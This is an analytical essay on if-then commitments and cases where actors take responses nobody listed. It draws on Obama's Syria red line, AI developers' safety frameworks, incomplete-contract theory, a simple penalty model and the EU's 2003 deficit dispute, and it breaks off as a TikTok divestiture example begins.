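# If-then commitments and forecasts when the actor takes an option nobody listed

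## What an if-then commitment is, and what counts as an option nobody listed

An if-then commitment is a statement made in advance that an actor will respond in a specified way if a specified condition occurs. Governments make such commitments in treaties and warnings, companies write them into contracts, and since 2023 the developers of the most capable AI systems have published them as promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Forecasters estimate how likely a response is if the condition occurs. Both commitments and forecasts tend to be based on a short list of things the actor might do. Sometimes the condition occurs and the actor does something nobody listed, as the United States did in Syria in 2013.

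### The red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012 a reporter asked President Barack Obama whether he envisaged using the US military in Syria, if only to keep the country's chemical weapons safe. Obama answered that the red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" (The White House, 2012). He said that crossing it would change his calculus and bring "enormous consequences", but did not name any of them.

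Obama had stated only the condition, and journalists inferred the response. The next day, Democracy Now!'s headline, *Obama Threatens Military Action if Syria Uses Chemical Weapons* (2012), presented the remark as a threat of force. Klapper (2012), in *Obama calls WMD his 'red line' in Syria*, was more careful and described a point at which the administration "could feel forced to intervene militarily". The inference was fair, since the question had been about the military.

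The Obama administration found that Syria had crossed the line before the attack that made the line famous. In June 2013, *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes* reported that US intelligence had high confidence that Bashar al-Assad's government had used chemical weapons, including the nerve agent sarin, on a small scale several times in the past year. The estimated death toll was 100 to 150. Obama had warned that chemical weapons use would change his calculus, Rhodes wrote, "and it has". In response, Obama increased non-lethal aid to the civilian opposition and expanded assistance to the rebels' Supreme Military Council.

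On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs of Damascus. Obama said more than a thousand people died, hundreds of them children. In a speech ten days later, reprinted in Small Wars Journal as *Statement by the President on Syria* (2013), he said he had decided that the United States should carry out a limited strike on Syrian government targets, and that Congress should vote on it first, although he believed he could order the strike without its approval. The British Parliament had just voted down a similar plan.

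Congress never held that vote. Secretary of State John Kerry had said that Assad could give up his arsenal, but immediately added that Assad "isn't about to do it, and it can't be done, obviously", according to a news report that Derechos Human Rights reproduces. Russia then offered to help make it happen. In *Address to the Nation on the Situation in Syria*, Obama (2013) partly credited the threat of force for the offer and asked congressional leaders to postpone the vote. Four days later, on 14 September, Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, reached an agreement.

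Its text, the United Nations' *Framework for elimination of Syrian chemical weapons* (2013), gave Syria a week to submit a full list of its weapons and facilities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, were to finish their first visits by November, and the whole programme was to be eliminated by mid-2014. Kerry and Lavrov also wrote a new if-then commitment into the deal. If Syria failed to comply, or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons, the Security Council, where Russia holds a veto, should impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force.

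On 23 June 2014 the OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014) announced that the last of the roughly 1,300 metric tons of declared material had left Syria. Destroying it took longer than the framework allowed, and NDTV blamed the slipping timetable on both Assad's delays and the civil war. CBS News' *All of Syria's declared chemical weapons removed, official says* quoted the OPCW's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, who vouched only for what Syria had declared: "We cannot say Syria doesn't possess chemical weapons any more."

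His caution was justified. Government forces used sarin again at Latamneh in 2017, and documented sarin and chlorine attacks killed or injured thousands of civilians over the war, according to The National (2026). After Assad's fall, OPCW inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets at undeclared sites, the Associated Press (2026) reported in May. Some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that these were the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014.

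### The parts of an if-then commitment

A complete if-then commitment has six parts. The first is the trigger, which is the condition in the "if" half. Obama's red line had little more than a trigger. The second is the determination, a formal finding that the trigger has fired. The third and fourth are the response and its deadline. A careful drafter also includes exceptions, or escape clauses, which let the actor depart from the response in circumstances named beforehand, and a rule for who may amend the text.

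AI policy has much fuller examples, and the phrase "if-then commitment" is now common because of that field. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major AI companies to lay out "if-then" commitments, meaning specific safety measures they would take if they found specific "red-line capabilities" in their systems. The version most people now have in mind comes from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* by Karnofsky (2024), who credits an earlier paper with the term. He states the commitment as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also promises to delay deployment or development, if needed, until the mitigations are ready. Karnofsky has an interest in the idea, since he helped to develop it in 2023 and is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that adopted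 it.

In his extended example, the trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and he suggests counting a 10 percent chance as substantial. If a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

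It is difficult to determine whether a model has reached a tripwire. The ideal test would give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can responsibly run that test, so developers use easier ones, such as biology questions. A model that fails the easy tests is surely far from the tripwire, but passing them doesn't establish that a model is near it. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest the capability is close. Three months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that vaguely worded tripwires would leave much room for interpretation once models passed the easy tests.

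If-then commitments are attractive because people can sign up to them without agreeing on when AI models will become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous models soon gets safeguards soon, while someone who thinks they are decades away expects to pay for little more than the tests.

| Part | Obama's red line, 2012 | Karnofsky's example for AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Chemical weapons "moving around or being utilized" | A model can coach a novice to a catastrophic weapon |
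| Determination | Left unsaid; in practice US intelligence and the president | The developer's tests, with outside audits as a hope |
| Response | "Enormous consequences" | Safeguards against misuse and theft; delay if they are not ready |
| Deadline | None | Before the developer deploys or stores the model |
| Exceptions | None | Possible clause for when a rival outside the scheme is close to pulling ahead |
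| Power to amend | Left unsaid | Companies refine their own policies |

AI developers put if-then commitments into safety frameworks, which are published policies that link capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both date from 2023. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the later spread of company frameworks to those pledges. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. If-then commitments remain a key part of these frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its example, which closely resembles Karnofsky's, is a developer that adds enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model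 can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction.

Some frameworks leave the "then" unspecified. Karnofsky points out that the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework described dangerous capability levels and a range of mitigations but did not match mitigations to levels, leaving the company to decide case by case. This is a milder form of what Obama did, and it similarly leaves outsiders to guess the response from context.

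A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome, assuming a stated condition occurs. In 2012, a forecaster might have estimated the probability that the United States would strike Assad's forces within three months if they used chemical weapons. This is P(strike | use) = P(strike and use) / P(use), and the forecast lapses if the weapons are never used. A yes-or-no question can still be resolved if the president does something unexpected, because anything short of a strike counts as a no. But that "no" doesn't distinguish a president who does nothing from one who negotiates the removal of the chemical arsenal, as in the Geneva deal. If the only answers had been "strike" and "no action", neither would have described the Geneva deal, and whoever had to resolve the question and score the forecasters would have had no answer to choose. Adding a residual outcome, such as "anything else",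 would have prevented this.

### What makes an option unlisted

A listed response is an action named in the commitment or forecast question as one that may follow the trigger. An unlisted option is any other action the actor takes after the trigger fires, or to keep it from firing, except openly refusing to give a listed response or using a written exception.

Compliance is usually easy to recognise. Karnofsky's formula lists delay alongside mitigation, so a developer that reaches the tripwire with no safeguards ready has complied if it halts. In an open breach, the actor accepts that the trigger has fired but declines to do what it promised. Obama would have committed an open breach if he had announced after Ghouta that he had changed his mind and would do nothing. An actor that says nothing and does not act has not openly refused, so its conduct belongs with the unlisted options.

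An escape clause counts as a listed option only if the actor wrote it before crossing the tripwire. Suppose a developer continues past its tripwire because a less careful rival is about to overtake it. The developer is using its policy if the policy already contained the exception that Karnofsky describes, but it is taking an unlisted option if it thinks of that reasoning only after crossing the tripwire.

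A trigger that never fires creates no duty, and a developer whose model happens to lack the dangerous capability has nothing to explain. But a developer that helps keep the trigger from firing has taken an unlisted option. It might stop running the decisive test, or it might remove weapons-related material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Most people would applaud the second, so calling an option unlisted doesn't imply blame.

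Syria presents a further problem because Obama's 2012 red line remark stated no specific response, so there was no list of options. He spoke of "enormous consequences", which could cover almost anything, so on a literal reading either every later action was unlisted or none was. The sensible remedy is to use the list that the people addressed could reasonably have understood at the time, which in this case was military action or a climbdown. Obama had also named a strike himself by 31 August 2013. The disarmament deal was an unlisted option on either basis.

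Unlisted options fall into five kinds, depending on what the actor changes: the timing, the finding that the trigger has fired, the response, the text of the commitment, or the parties to it. The American handling of the red line includes an example of each.

Obama changed the timing of the strike when he went to Congress. He had already decided to strike and believed he had the authority, and his top general had told him the strike would work as well in a month as the next day. The delay made little military difference, and it left time for the Russian offer.

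In April 2013, when evidence of small chemical attacks was already accumulating, a White House official told reporters that the line was crossed "when we firmly establish that there has been chemical weapons use" (Farley 2013, *Obama's Blurry Red Line*). By this account, the trigger had changed from the use of the weapons to proof of their use, to a standard that the administration would set and apply. There were good reasons to want solid evidence before a war, but the change delayed any response until June.

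The administration changed its response twice. In June it sent aid to the opposition, a much weaker response than people had expected. In September it accepted the disarmament deal, which was a different kind of response.

The wording of the commitment changed without any announcement. In 2012 the trigger had included chemical weapons "moving around". By April 2013, in a letter to Senators John McCain and Carl Levin that Farley quotes, the White House described the trigger as the use of the weapons or their transfer to terrorist groups, and no longer included movement inside Syria. AI developers make such changes more formally, by issuing new versions of their policies, as Anthropic has done.

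On 4 September 2013, while the strike was still pending, Obama tried to change who was party to the commitment. "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line," he told a press conference in Stockholm, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention and an American statute, the Syria Accountability Act. On that account, the world was also responsible for enforcing the line. Farley's argument is stronger. The convention and the statute both prohibit the weapons, but neither authorises a unilateral military response, and Obama himself had tied chemical weapons to American military involvement.

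These kinds can overlap. The Geneva deal brought in Russia and the OPCW as new parties, but it fits best as a change of response because it replaced a strike. Escape clauses are not a separate kind, because using an existing one falls outside the definition and adding one after the event is a change of text.

### Wording and purpose

The definition is hard to apply in two cases. In the first, a developer has promised to install a filter against weapons-related requests once a model crosses its tripwire. When the model crosses it, the developer skips the filter and offers the model only to a dozen vetted laboratories, so that no novice can get access. This serves the purpose of the promise but doesn't follow its wording. In the second, a developer makes the same promise and installs the filter, but any patient user can get around it in an afternoon. The developer has done what the promise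 literally required without achieving its purpose.

Judged by wording, the first developer has taken an unlisted option and the second has complied. Judged by purpose, the verdicts swap.

There is a serious case for defining commitments by their purpose. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a problem with specifying red lines. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. The same presumably goes for responses, since a commitment to add a filter can be met with a useless one.

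The actor usually gets to say what a commitment's purpose was, and may do so late. Obama set out the aims of the strike most fully on 10 September 2013, more than a year after the red line and in the same speech in which he put the strike on hold. Outsiders can check whether a filter exists, but they may argue for years about whether a purpose has been served. The definition of an unlisted option therefore depends on the commitment's wording, and by that definition the first developer has taken one and the second has not. This only classifies what the two developers did, and the first still behaved better than the second.

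A drafter can narrow the gap by writing the purpose into the response. Karnofsky's example does this by specifying a result, namely that a determined user "would reliably fail" to get the advice, without specifying the means. Under that wording, the vetted laboratories comply but the leaky filter does not. Compliance is harder to judge, however, because someone must decide what counts as reliable, and under a voluntary policy the developer is likely to make that decision.

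Obama's 2012 wording on Syria is too loose to judge whether he kept the commitment. Aid to rebels and disarmament are both consequences, and nobody had said how large "enormous" was. The public heard a commitment to a military strike, and Obama adopted that version after Ghouta, but he did not carry out the strike. By the wording standard, he therefore clearly failed to perform that version of the commitment, taking an unlisted option instead.

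The purpose standard gives a mixed result. Obama named three aims for the strike: to deter Assad from using chemical weapons, to degrade his ability to use them, and to show the world that the United States would not tolerate their use. The deal failed to deter Assad, who used chemical weapons again at Latamneh and elsewhere. It probably degraded his ability more than the strike would have, since it is hard to see how a bombing campaign "limited in duration and scope" could have disposed of 1,300 tons of chemicals. Whether it met the third aim depends on whether one sees losing a declared arsenal but staying in power as a penalty for Assad or a good outcome for him.

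The verdict on whether the deal achieved its purpose has also changed with the evidence. In the summer of 2014 an observer could reasonably have called the deal a success, subject to Üzümcü's warning. The finds of 2026 make that harder. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, counts more than 70 recovered rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, and calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The OPCW, as quoted by the Associated Press, refers more neutrally to undeclared munitions at undeclared locations. Seventy munitions are few compared with the 1,300 tons removed, but for deterrence the amount removed mattered less than whether Assad kept enough to attack again, and he did. A ruling on the strike was possible within weeks of the deal, but a final ruling on the disarmament may never be possible. Syria's current ambassador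 to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that he does not expect a fully accurate declaration of the old arsenal to be possible.

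## Why actors look for options outside the list

Once a trigger has fired, an actor can do what it promised, openly refuse, or do something else. There are three common explanations for the last choice. The drafters may have failed to foresee the situation, or to describe it in terms anyone could enforce. The promised response may no longer suit the actor. Or the actor may expect observers to punish ambiguous conduct less than a plain breach. All three can explain the same departure, but they predict different patterns.

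### Gaps in the text

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every circumstance. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked who decides when a contract has a gap. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns that a second print run, which the contract doesn't cover, would be profitable. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control, meaning the owner's right to decide everything about an asset except what they have signed away.

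Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The mine can then demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal.

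If this explanation is right, we should expect unlisted options to cluster where drafters had the least experience, and expect whoever controls the asset to choose them. Hart gives the example of private prisons. Their contracts cover food, hygiene and health care in detail but leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of guards, so a contractor can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards. An AI developer is in much the same position as the printer, because it owns the model and decides whatever its voluntary policy leaves out.

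The parties to a contract can try to deal with gaps in it by agreeing on a procedure for revising the terms. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, found that such procedures are severely limited, because the parties can always scrap the contract and negotiate another.

Maskin and Tirole objected in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that unforeseen events need not matter. People who can't picture future events may still be able to estimate what they stand to gain or lose. They can write a contract about those payoffs and fill in the physical details later, provided each side then has a reason to report the facts truthfully.

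Hart explains how this could work for the coal mine. Suppose the mine reports that clean coal costs 100 a ton to dig, but the plant suspects that the true figure is 60. If the plant challenges the report, the mine pays a large fine to a third party and gets the chance to sell at 80. A mine with costs of 60 would accept, which exposes the lie, and the plant would collect the fine. A mine with costs of 100 would refuse, and the plant would pay a fine for its mistaken challenge. The mine can foresee this, so it reports its true cost at the start.

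Maskin and Tirole's result requires that the parties either can commit not to renegotiate or are risk-averse. Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) responds with a model in which contracts do stay incomplete, but Hart now says he is uncomfortable with its strong assumptions. His better argument is that eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he knew of no contract that used the procedure their result relies on, and he concludes that people are not fully rational. Maskin's *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (2002) accepts the insights of incomplete-contract theory and questions only its foundations.

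The objection is a reason to promise a result in an if-then commitment when nobody can foresee how to achieve it, as Karnofsky does in his example. But the coal mine's procedure also needs a counterparty that can challenge a false report and collect a fine, and a voluntary safety framework doesn't have one.

### A promise that no longer suits the actor

Even perfect foresight would not make actors keep their promises. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do worse by always choosing the best policy for the current situation than by following a fixed rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

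One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is building on a flood plain. To put numbers on it, suppose houses there are worth 50 more than they cost to build, floods would do 90 of damage, and levees cost 70. If people believed the government would never build levees, nobody would build there. Once the houses exist, however, spending 70 to prevent 90 of damage is the right decision. People know this, so they build, the government adds the levees, and society ends up 20 worse off. By the time the government decides, the houses are already built, so it ignores how the expectation of levees influenced the builders. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers need not be short-sighted, stupid or evil for this to happen.

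A developer's promise to pause has a similar structure. The promise immediately earns trust from governments, staff and customers. By the time a model reaches the tripwire, the developer has already had much of that benefit, and most of the drawbacks are still to come. A developer that made the promise sincerely may now sincerely believe that pausing would be a mistake. Time inconsistency therefore predicts that actors will break even clear promises about exactly the situations the drafters foresaw. It doesn't explain why an actor would avoid openly refusing to keep its promise.

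Kydland and Prescott recommend rules that are simple enough to make any deviation obvious and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. Such a delay conflicts with Karnofsky's view that companies should keep refining their policies as they learn.

### Conduct that observers hesitate to punish

According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed in the late 1940s to have defeated his rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". In *The Art of Commitment*, his Cold War analysis of threats and promises, Schelling thought a child must have invented the method. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades deeper, and soon the parents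 are calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

The method works because some level of trespass will go unpunished, and nobody knows exactly what that level is. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. An intruder can therefore try something small, call it an accident if anyone objects, and go further if nobody does.

Schelling was mainly describing how adversaries get around other people's commitments, but ambiguity also helps an actor get out of its own. Less than six weeks before President Kennedy's address on the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet government warned that an attack on Cuba would be "the beginning of the unleashing of war". When Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of the island, the Soviet government accused him of piracy and promised a powerful blow if the aggressors unleashed war. Schelling took this to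 imply that piracy was not yet war, so the Soviet Union did not have to respond.

If this explanation is right, departures should tend to be small, gradual and deniable, and should often stop when someone objects. Schelling adds that salami tactics sometimes fail, and that a defender who can't enforce every detail may benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting.

Some experimental evidence suggests that excuses reduce punishment. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy et al., 2015) gave 2,226 survey respondents a scenario in which one country invades another and the US president either threatens to intervene or promises to stay out. The president lost support for breaking either commitment, and lost more for abandoning the threat. Some respondents also read that new information had prompted the change. They punished the president less, and even rewarded the president for abandoning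 the threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in 2021 and again found that the president lost support for abandoning a threat, but not for intervening after promising to stay out.

Both experiments tested open reversals, so they are only indirect evidence about unlisted options. *Backing up, not backing down* (2019) points out that real leaders often do something between following through and backing down, such as imposing sanctions after threatening force.

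### A numerical model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how penalties affect the choice. Suppose that after the trigger fires, the actor loses 100 by complying and 80 by breaching openly. If it takes an unlisted option, it loses 30, plus a further 80 if observers treat the option as a breach, which happens with probability q. Its expected loss is then 30 + 80q. The actor would otherwise breach openly, so it takes the unlisted option when 30 + 80q is below 80, or q is below 0.625. It may therefore take the option even when observers are somewhat more likely than not to call it a breach.

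If the penalty rises to 200, compliance, at 100, costs less than open breach, and the unlisted option costs 30 + 200q. The actor takes the unlisted option only if q is below 0.35. The higher penalty narrows the range of q in which the actor takes that option, but no finite penalty eliminates the range while the unlisted option costs less to carry out than compliance.

More generally, if compliance costs C, the breach penalty is B and the unlisted option costs U to carry out, the limit on q is (min(C, B) − U) / B. With U at 30, the limits are:

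| Cost of compliance | Penalty 80 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 200 | Penalty 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 150 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

A modest increase in the penalty can backfire by making the unlisted option more attractive. When compliance costs 100, raising the penalty from 80 to 100 raises the limit from 0.625 to 0.70. At a penalty of 80, the actor would choose open breach from the listed options, and the increase adds 20 to the cost of that choice but only 20q to the cost of the unlisted option. The limit doesn't fall back to 0.625 until the penalty reaches 112.

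Reducing the cost of compliance can work better than raising the penalty. At a penalty of 200, halving the cost of compliance to 50 reduces the limit from 0.35 to 0.10. Achieving the same reduction through the penalty alone would require raising it to 700. AI developers therefore have a reason to build safeguards before a model reaches the tripwire, while they can still do so without a long delay.

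Heavy penalties probably work less well than the model implies, because it treats q as fixed. When penalties are severe, observers may be more reluctant to call something a breach, and the actor has more reason to spend money making its conduct look ambiguous.

### When a departure is an improvement

The model includes only the actor's costs, but a departure that benefits the actor may benefit everyone. Efficient breach is an example from contract law. If keeping a promise costs one party 100 and is worth only 60 to the other, the first party can break it, pay 60 in compensation, and save 40 without leaving the other worse off. The actor also often knows more when the trigger fires than the drafters did when they wrote the promise.

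Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, make a similar case for escape clauses. In their model, two governments first bargain over the penalty for using an escape clause, then set trade barriers in each period that follows. The political pressure to protect domestic firms changes unpredictably from one period to the next. When the pressure is severe, a government without an escape clause may abandon the agreement. With one, it can raise its barriers for a while, accept the penalty, and return to cooperation with its reputation intact. Governments use the clause all the time if the penalty is too small and leave the agreement if it is too large. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that greater uncertainty about domestic politics makes escape clauses more useful, and that some trade agreements would have been politically impossible without them.

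An actor will also ignore an escape clause that costs more than an unlisted option. With a breach penalty of 200 and q at 0.25, an unlisted option costs the actor 80, so it would use an escape clause priced at 70 but not one priced at 90. In trade law, governments can similarly choose a cheaper exit over a more expensive one, although both are in the rules. A government that used the escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade owed compensation to the exporters it harmed. It could avoid paying by accusing them of unfair trade under antidumping law, which some economists therefore call "a poor man's" escape clause.

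Flexibility can also cause resentment. In laboratory experiments that Hart ran with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder, buyers chose either a fixed price of about 10 or a range from about 10 to 16, from which they would pick a price later. The range allowed trade even when the seller's costs turned out to be high. But sellers who got a low price from the range often retaliated by performing poorly, which Hart calls shading. Sellers rarely did this under the fixed price, although it was just as low, and buyers earned more with it.

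The argument that breaking a commitment can be efficient depends on the actor bearing a penalty for it. Rosendorff and Milner's governments incur a penalty each time they use the escape clause, but an actor that takes an unlisted option may incur none. If an AI developer skips a promised safeguard, the people exposed to the added risk generally receive no compensation, so the developer's willingness to skip it is weak evidence that doing so is efficient.

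### Telling evasion from adaptation

An actor that takes an unlisted option is evading its commitment if it aims to avoid both the burden of the promised response and the penalty for breach. It is adapting if it has learned something the drafters did not know and its choice serves the commitment's purpose at least as well as following the wording would. Outsiders usually cannot observe the motive. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) analyses trade agreements in which each government alone knows how much political pressure it faces. A developer similarly knows more than anyone else about its models and finances.

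Citing new information proves little, because Levy and colleagues' results suggest that evaders also have good reason to cite it. It is more useful to check whether the information was new. Russia's offer to help disarm Syria was new in September 2013, and no drafter could have been expected to plan for it a year earlier. But when Obama drew the red line, he could have foreseen that evidence of a chemical attack might be uncertain, so this uncertainty was a weaker reason for changing the trigger from use to proof of use.

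A series of departures is more informative than one. New information should sometimes show that the promised response was too weak, so an actor that is adapting to new information should sometimes do more than it promised, at greater cost. If every departure saves the actor money, evasion is the more likely explanation.

An adapting actor can also usually explain its reasons before it departs from the listed options. If there is someone whose consent it can seek, it can ask first, as a borrower asks a lender to relax a debt covenant. Secrecy is a bad sign, although a developer might have security reasons for withholding details.

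The most direct test is to make evasion easier to detect without changing anything else, for example by giving auditors access to a developer's test results. This raises q for a disguised breach. If the departures then stop, they were probably evasions, because an actor with a good reason to depart should continue, provided it trusts the auditors to recognise that reason.

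## Postponing the promised response

An actor postpones a response when it accepts that the trigger has fired but delays the response, with or without setting a new date. Obama did this in 2013 when he asked Congress to vote on a strike he had already decided to carry out. Postponement is easy to defend because the actor can keep promising the response, and each extra month of delay seems too short to punish the actor for.

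Some delays are part of the commitment. An escape clause may allow an extension, and under Karnofsky's formula for AI, the developer delays the dangerous activity until the safeguard is in place. If the developer postpones the safeguard instead, the activity goes ahead without it.

### France, Germany and the euro's deficit limit

Countries that adopted the euro agreed to avoid excessive budget deficits, normally those above 3 percent of GDP. A government that overspends inside a currency union can impose some of the costs on the other members. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 therefore set strict deadlines for an enforcement procedure already in the EU treaty. The pact was mainly a German initiative, according to *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005).

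The procedure is a series of if-then commitments, which the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004) sets out in full. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends each step, and national finance ministers, sitting as the Council, vote on it. If they find an excessive deficit, they recommend a correction and give the country at most four months to take effective action. If the country fails to act, the Council can formally establish the failure and, within a month, give notice, which means telling the country to take specific measures by a set date. A country that ignores the notice can be required to make an interest-free deposit and eventually to pay fines. The pact allows ten months for the whole sequence. These steps need two-thirds of the weighted votes, and a country can't vote on its own case.

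Under the pact, the procedure also goes into abeyance, or pauses, only when the country is complying with the Council's recommendation or notice. So unless France and Germany were complying, the ministers in November 2003 could only adopt the Commission's next steps against them, adopt those steps with changes, or vote them down. A resolution by EU leaders had even asked ministers who declined to act to publish their votes and give written reasons.

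The Council had found an excessive deficit in Germany in January 2003 and in France in June, and had told both countries to correct it by 2004. That autumn the Commission concluded that France had taken no effective action and that Germany's measures, which had looked adequate in May, were not enough. Germany didn't contest the forecast. The European Commission (2003) noted that the German finance minister had publicly admitted that the 2004 deficit would probably exceed 3 percent. The Commission asked the Council to give both countries notice, but also proposed extending the deadline to 2005.

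Ministers first put off the French case for three weeks, as Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, told Parliament (Hansard, 2003). On 25 November they voted on the Commission's recommendations, and none got the required majority. Dutzler and Hable attribute this to mutual support among countries that had deficit problems or expected to have them. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case but not on their own.

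The ministers then adopted a text that nobody had listed as an option, which they called conclusions. They recommended that both countries bring their deficits below 3 percent of GDP by 2005 and agreed to hold the procedure "in abeyance for the time being". They also said they were ready to give notice if either country broke its commitments. The terms were only slightly softer than the Commission's. France was to reduce its deficit, adjusted for the economic cycle, by 0.8 percent of GDP in 2004 instead of 1 percent, and Germany by 0.6 percent instead of 0.8.

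Both sides accepted 2005, so the date was hardly in dispute. The ministers postponed enforcement more than the budget cuts. Notice would have been legally binding, and it was the last step before sanctions, which the Council had never imposed. Dutzler and Hable consider this the main reason the ministers balked.

The case is only partly a postponement. The Council kept its finding that both deficits were excessive, so it accepted that the first trigger had been met. But it did not decide whether the two countries had failed to act, which was the trigger for the next step.

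The Council later argued that a weaker economy had made the 2004 deadline obsolete, and that it could not properly set a new one because the Commission refused to propose it. It also argued that saying nothing would have damaged the pact's credibility and unsettled the markets. RFE/RL (2003) reported that Hans Eichel, the German finance minister, called the decision "very reasonable", but that even some smaller states that had voted against the Commission admitted they might have set a dangerous precedent. The European Central Bank warned of "serious dangers" in its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*.

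### What the Court could and could not annul

The treaty barred the Commission from bringing ordinary infringement cases against France or Germany at this stage. The Commission sued the Council instead, in case C-27/04, and asked the Court of Justice to annul both the Council's failure to adopt the recommended steps and the conclusions ministers had adopted in their place.

On 13 July 2004 the Court declared the first claim inadmissible. A Council decision exists only if enough ministers vote for it, so the failed votes had produced nothing to annul. The passing of a deadline did not create an implied decision either, and the Council remained free to adopt the steps later. The Court pointed out that the Commission could instead bring a case for failure to act, but declined to say whether the Council could ever be obliged to give notice. Such a case might well have failed, since the treaty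 provides only that the Council "may" give notice.

The Court did annul two parts of the conclusions. The first was the decision to pause the procedure. The pact allowed a formal pause only for a country that was complying, and the ministers had also tied their next step to promises made by France and Germany instead of the Council's own recommendations. The second was the change to those recommendations, including moving the deadline from 2004 to 2005. The Council needed a new recommendation from the Commission to make that change, and it had used the wrong voting rules, which let only euro countries vote.

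The judges accepted, however, that the procedure stops in practice whenever ministers can't muster a majority. This gives ministers an odd incentive to leave a matter undecided rather than write down a new deadline and conditions, because only the written decision risks annulment, even though it tells the public more. Two days after the ruling, King (2004) observed in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* that it appeared to leave the Council free to ignore the Commission's recommendations.

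The new deadline stood despite the annulment, and neither France nor Germany paid a fine. In December 2004 the Commission concluded that 2005 should count as the deadline, and the Council agreed a month later. France cut its deficit to 2.9 percent in 2005, partly through large one-off revenues, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 30 January 2007 abrogating Decision 2003/487/EC* (2007), which closed the case. Germany missed the deadline. In March 2006 the Council gave Germany notice, the step it had avoided in 2003, and set a new deadline of 2007, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 5 June 2007 abrogating Decision 2003/89/EC* (2007) recounts. Germany met that deadline a year early, with a deficit of 1.7 percent in 2006, according to Agence Europe's *Commission recommends abrogation of excessive deficit procedures against Germany, Greece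 and Malta*.

The EU later made inaction harder. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (2011), a sanction that the Commission recommends against a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. Under this rule, known as reverse voting, a divided Council no longer blocks a fine. But the rule does not cover the earlier finding that a country has failed to act, so by itself it would not have been enough to get the Commission's 2003 recommendations adopted.

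### The TikTok deadline

In April 2024 the US Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which was aimed at TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The act generally forbids American companies to distribute, maintain or update an app that a foreign adversary controls. The Justice Department's *Foreign Adversary Apps* explains that the ban does not apply if the owner carries out a "qualified divestiture", a sale that ends this control in the president's judgment. For TikTok, the ban was due to begin on 19 January 2025.

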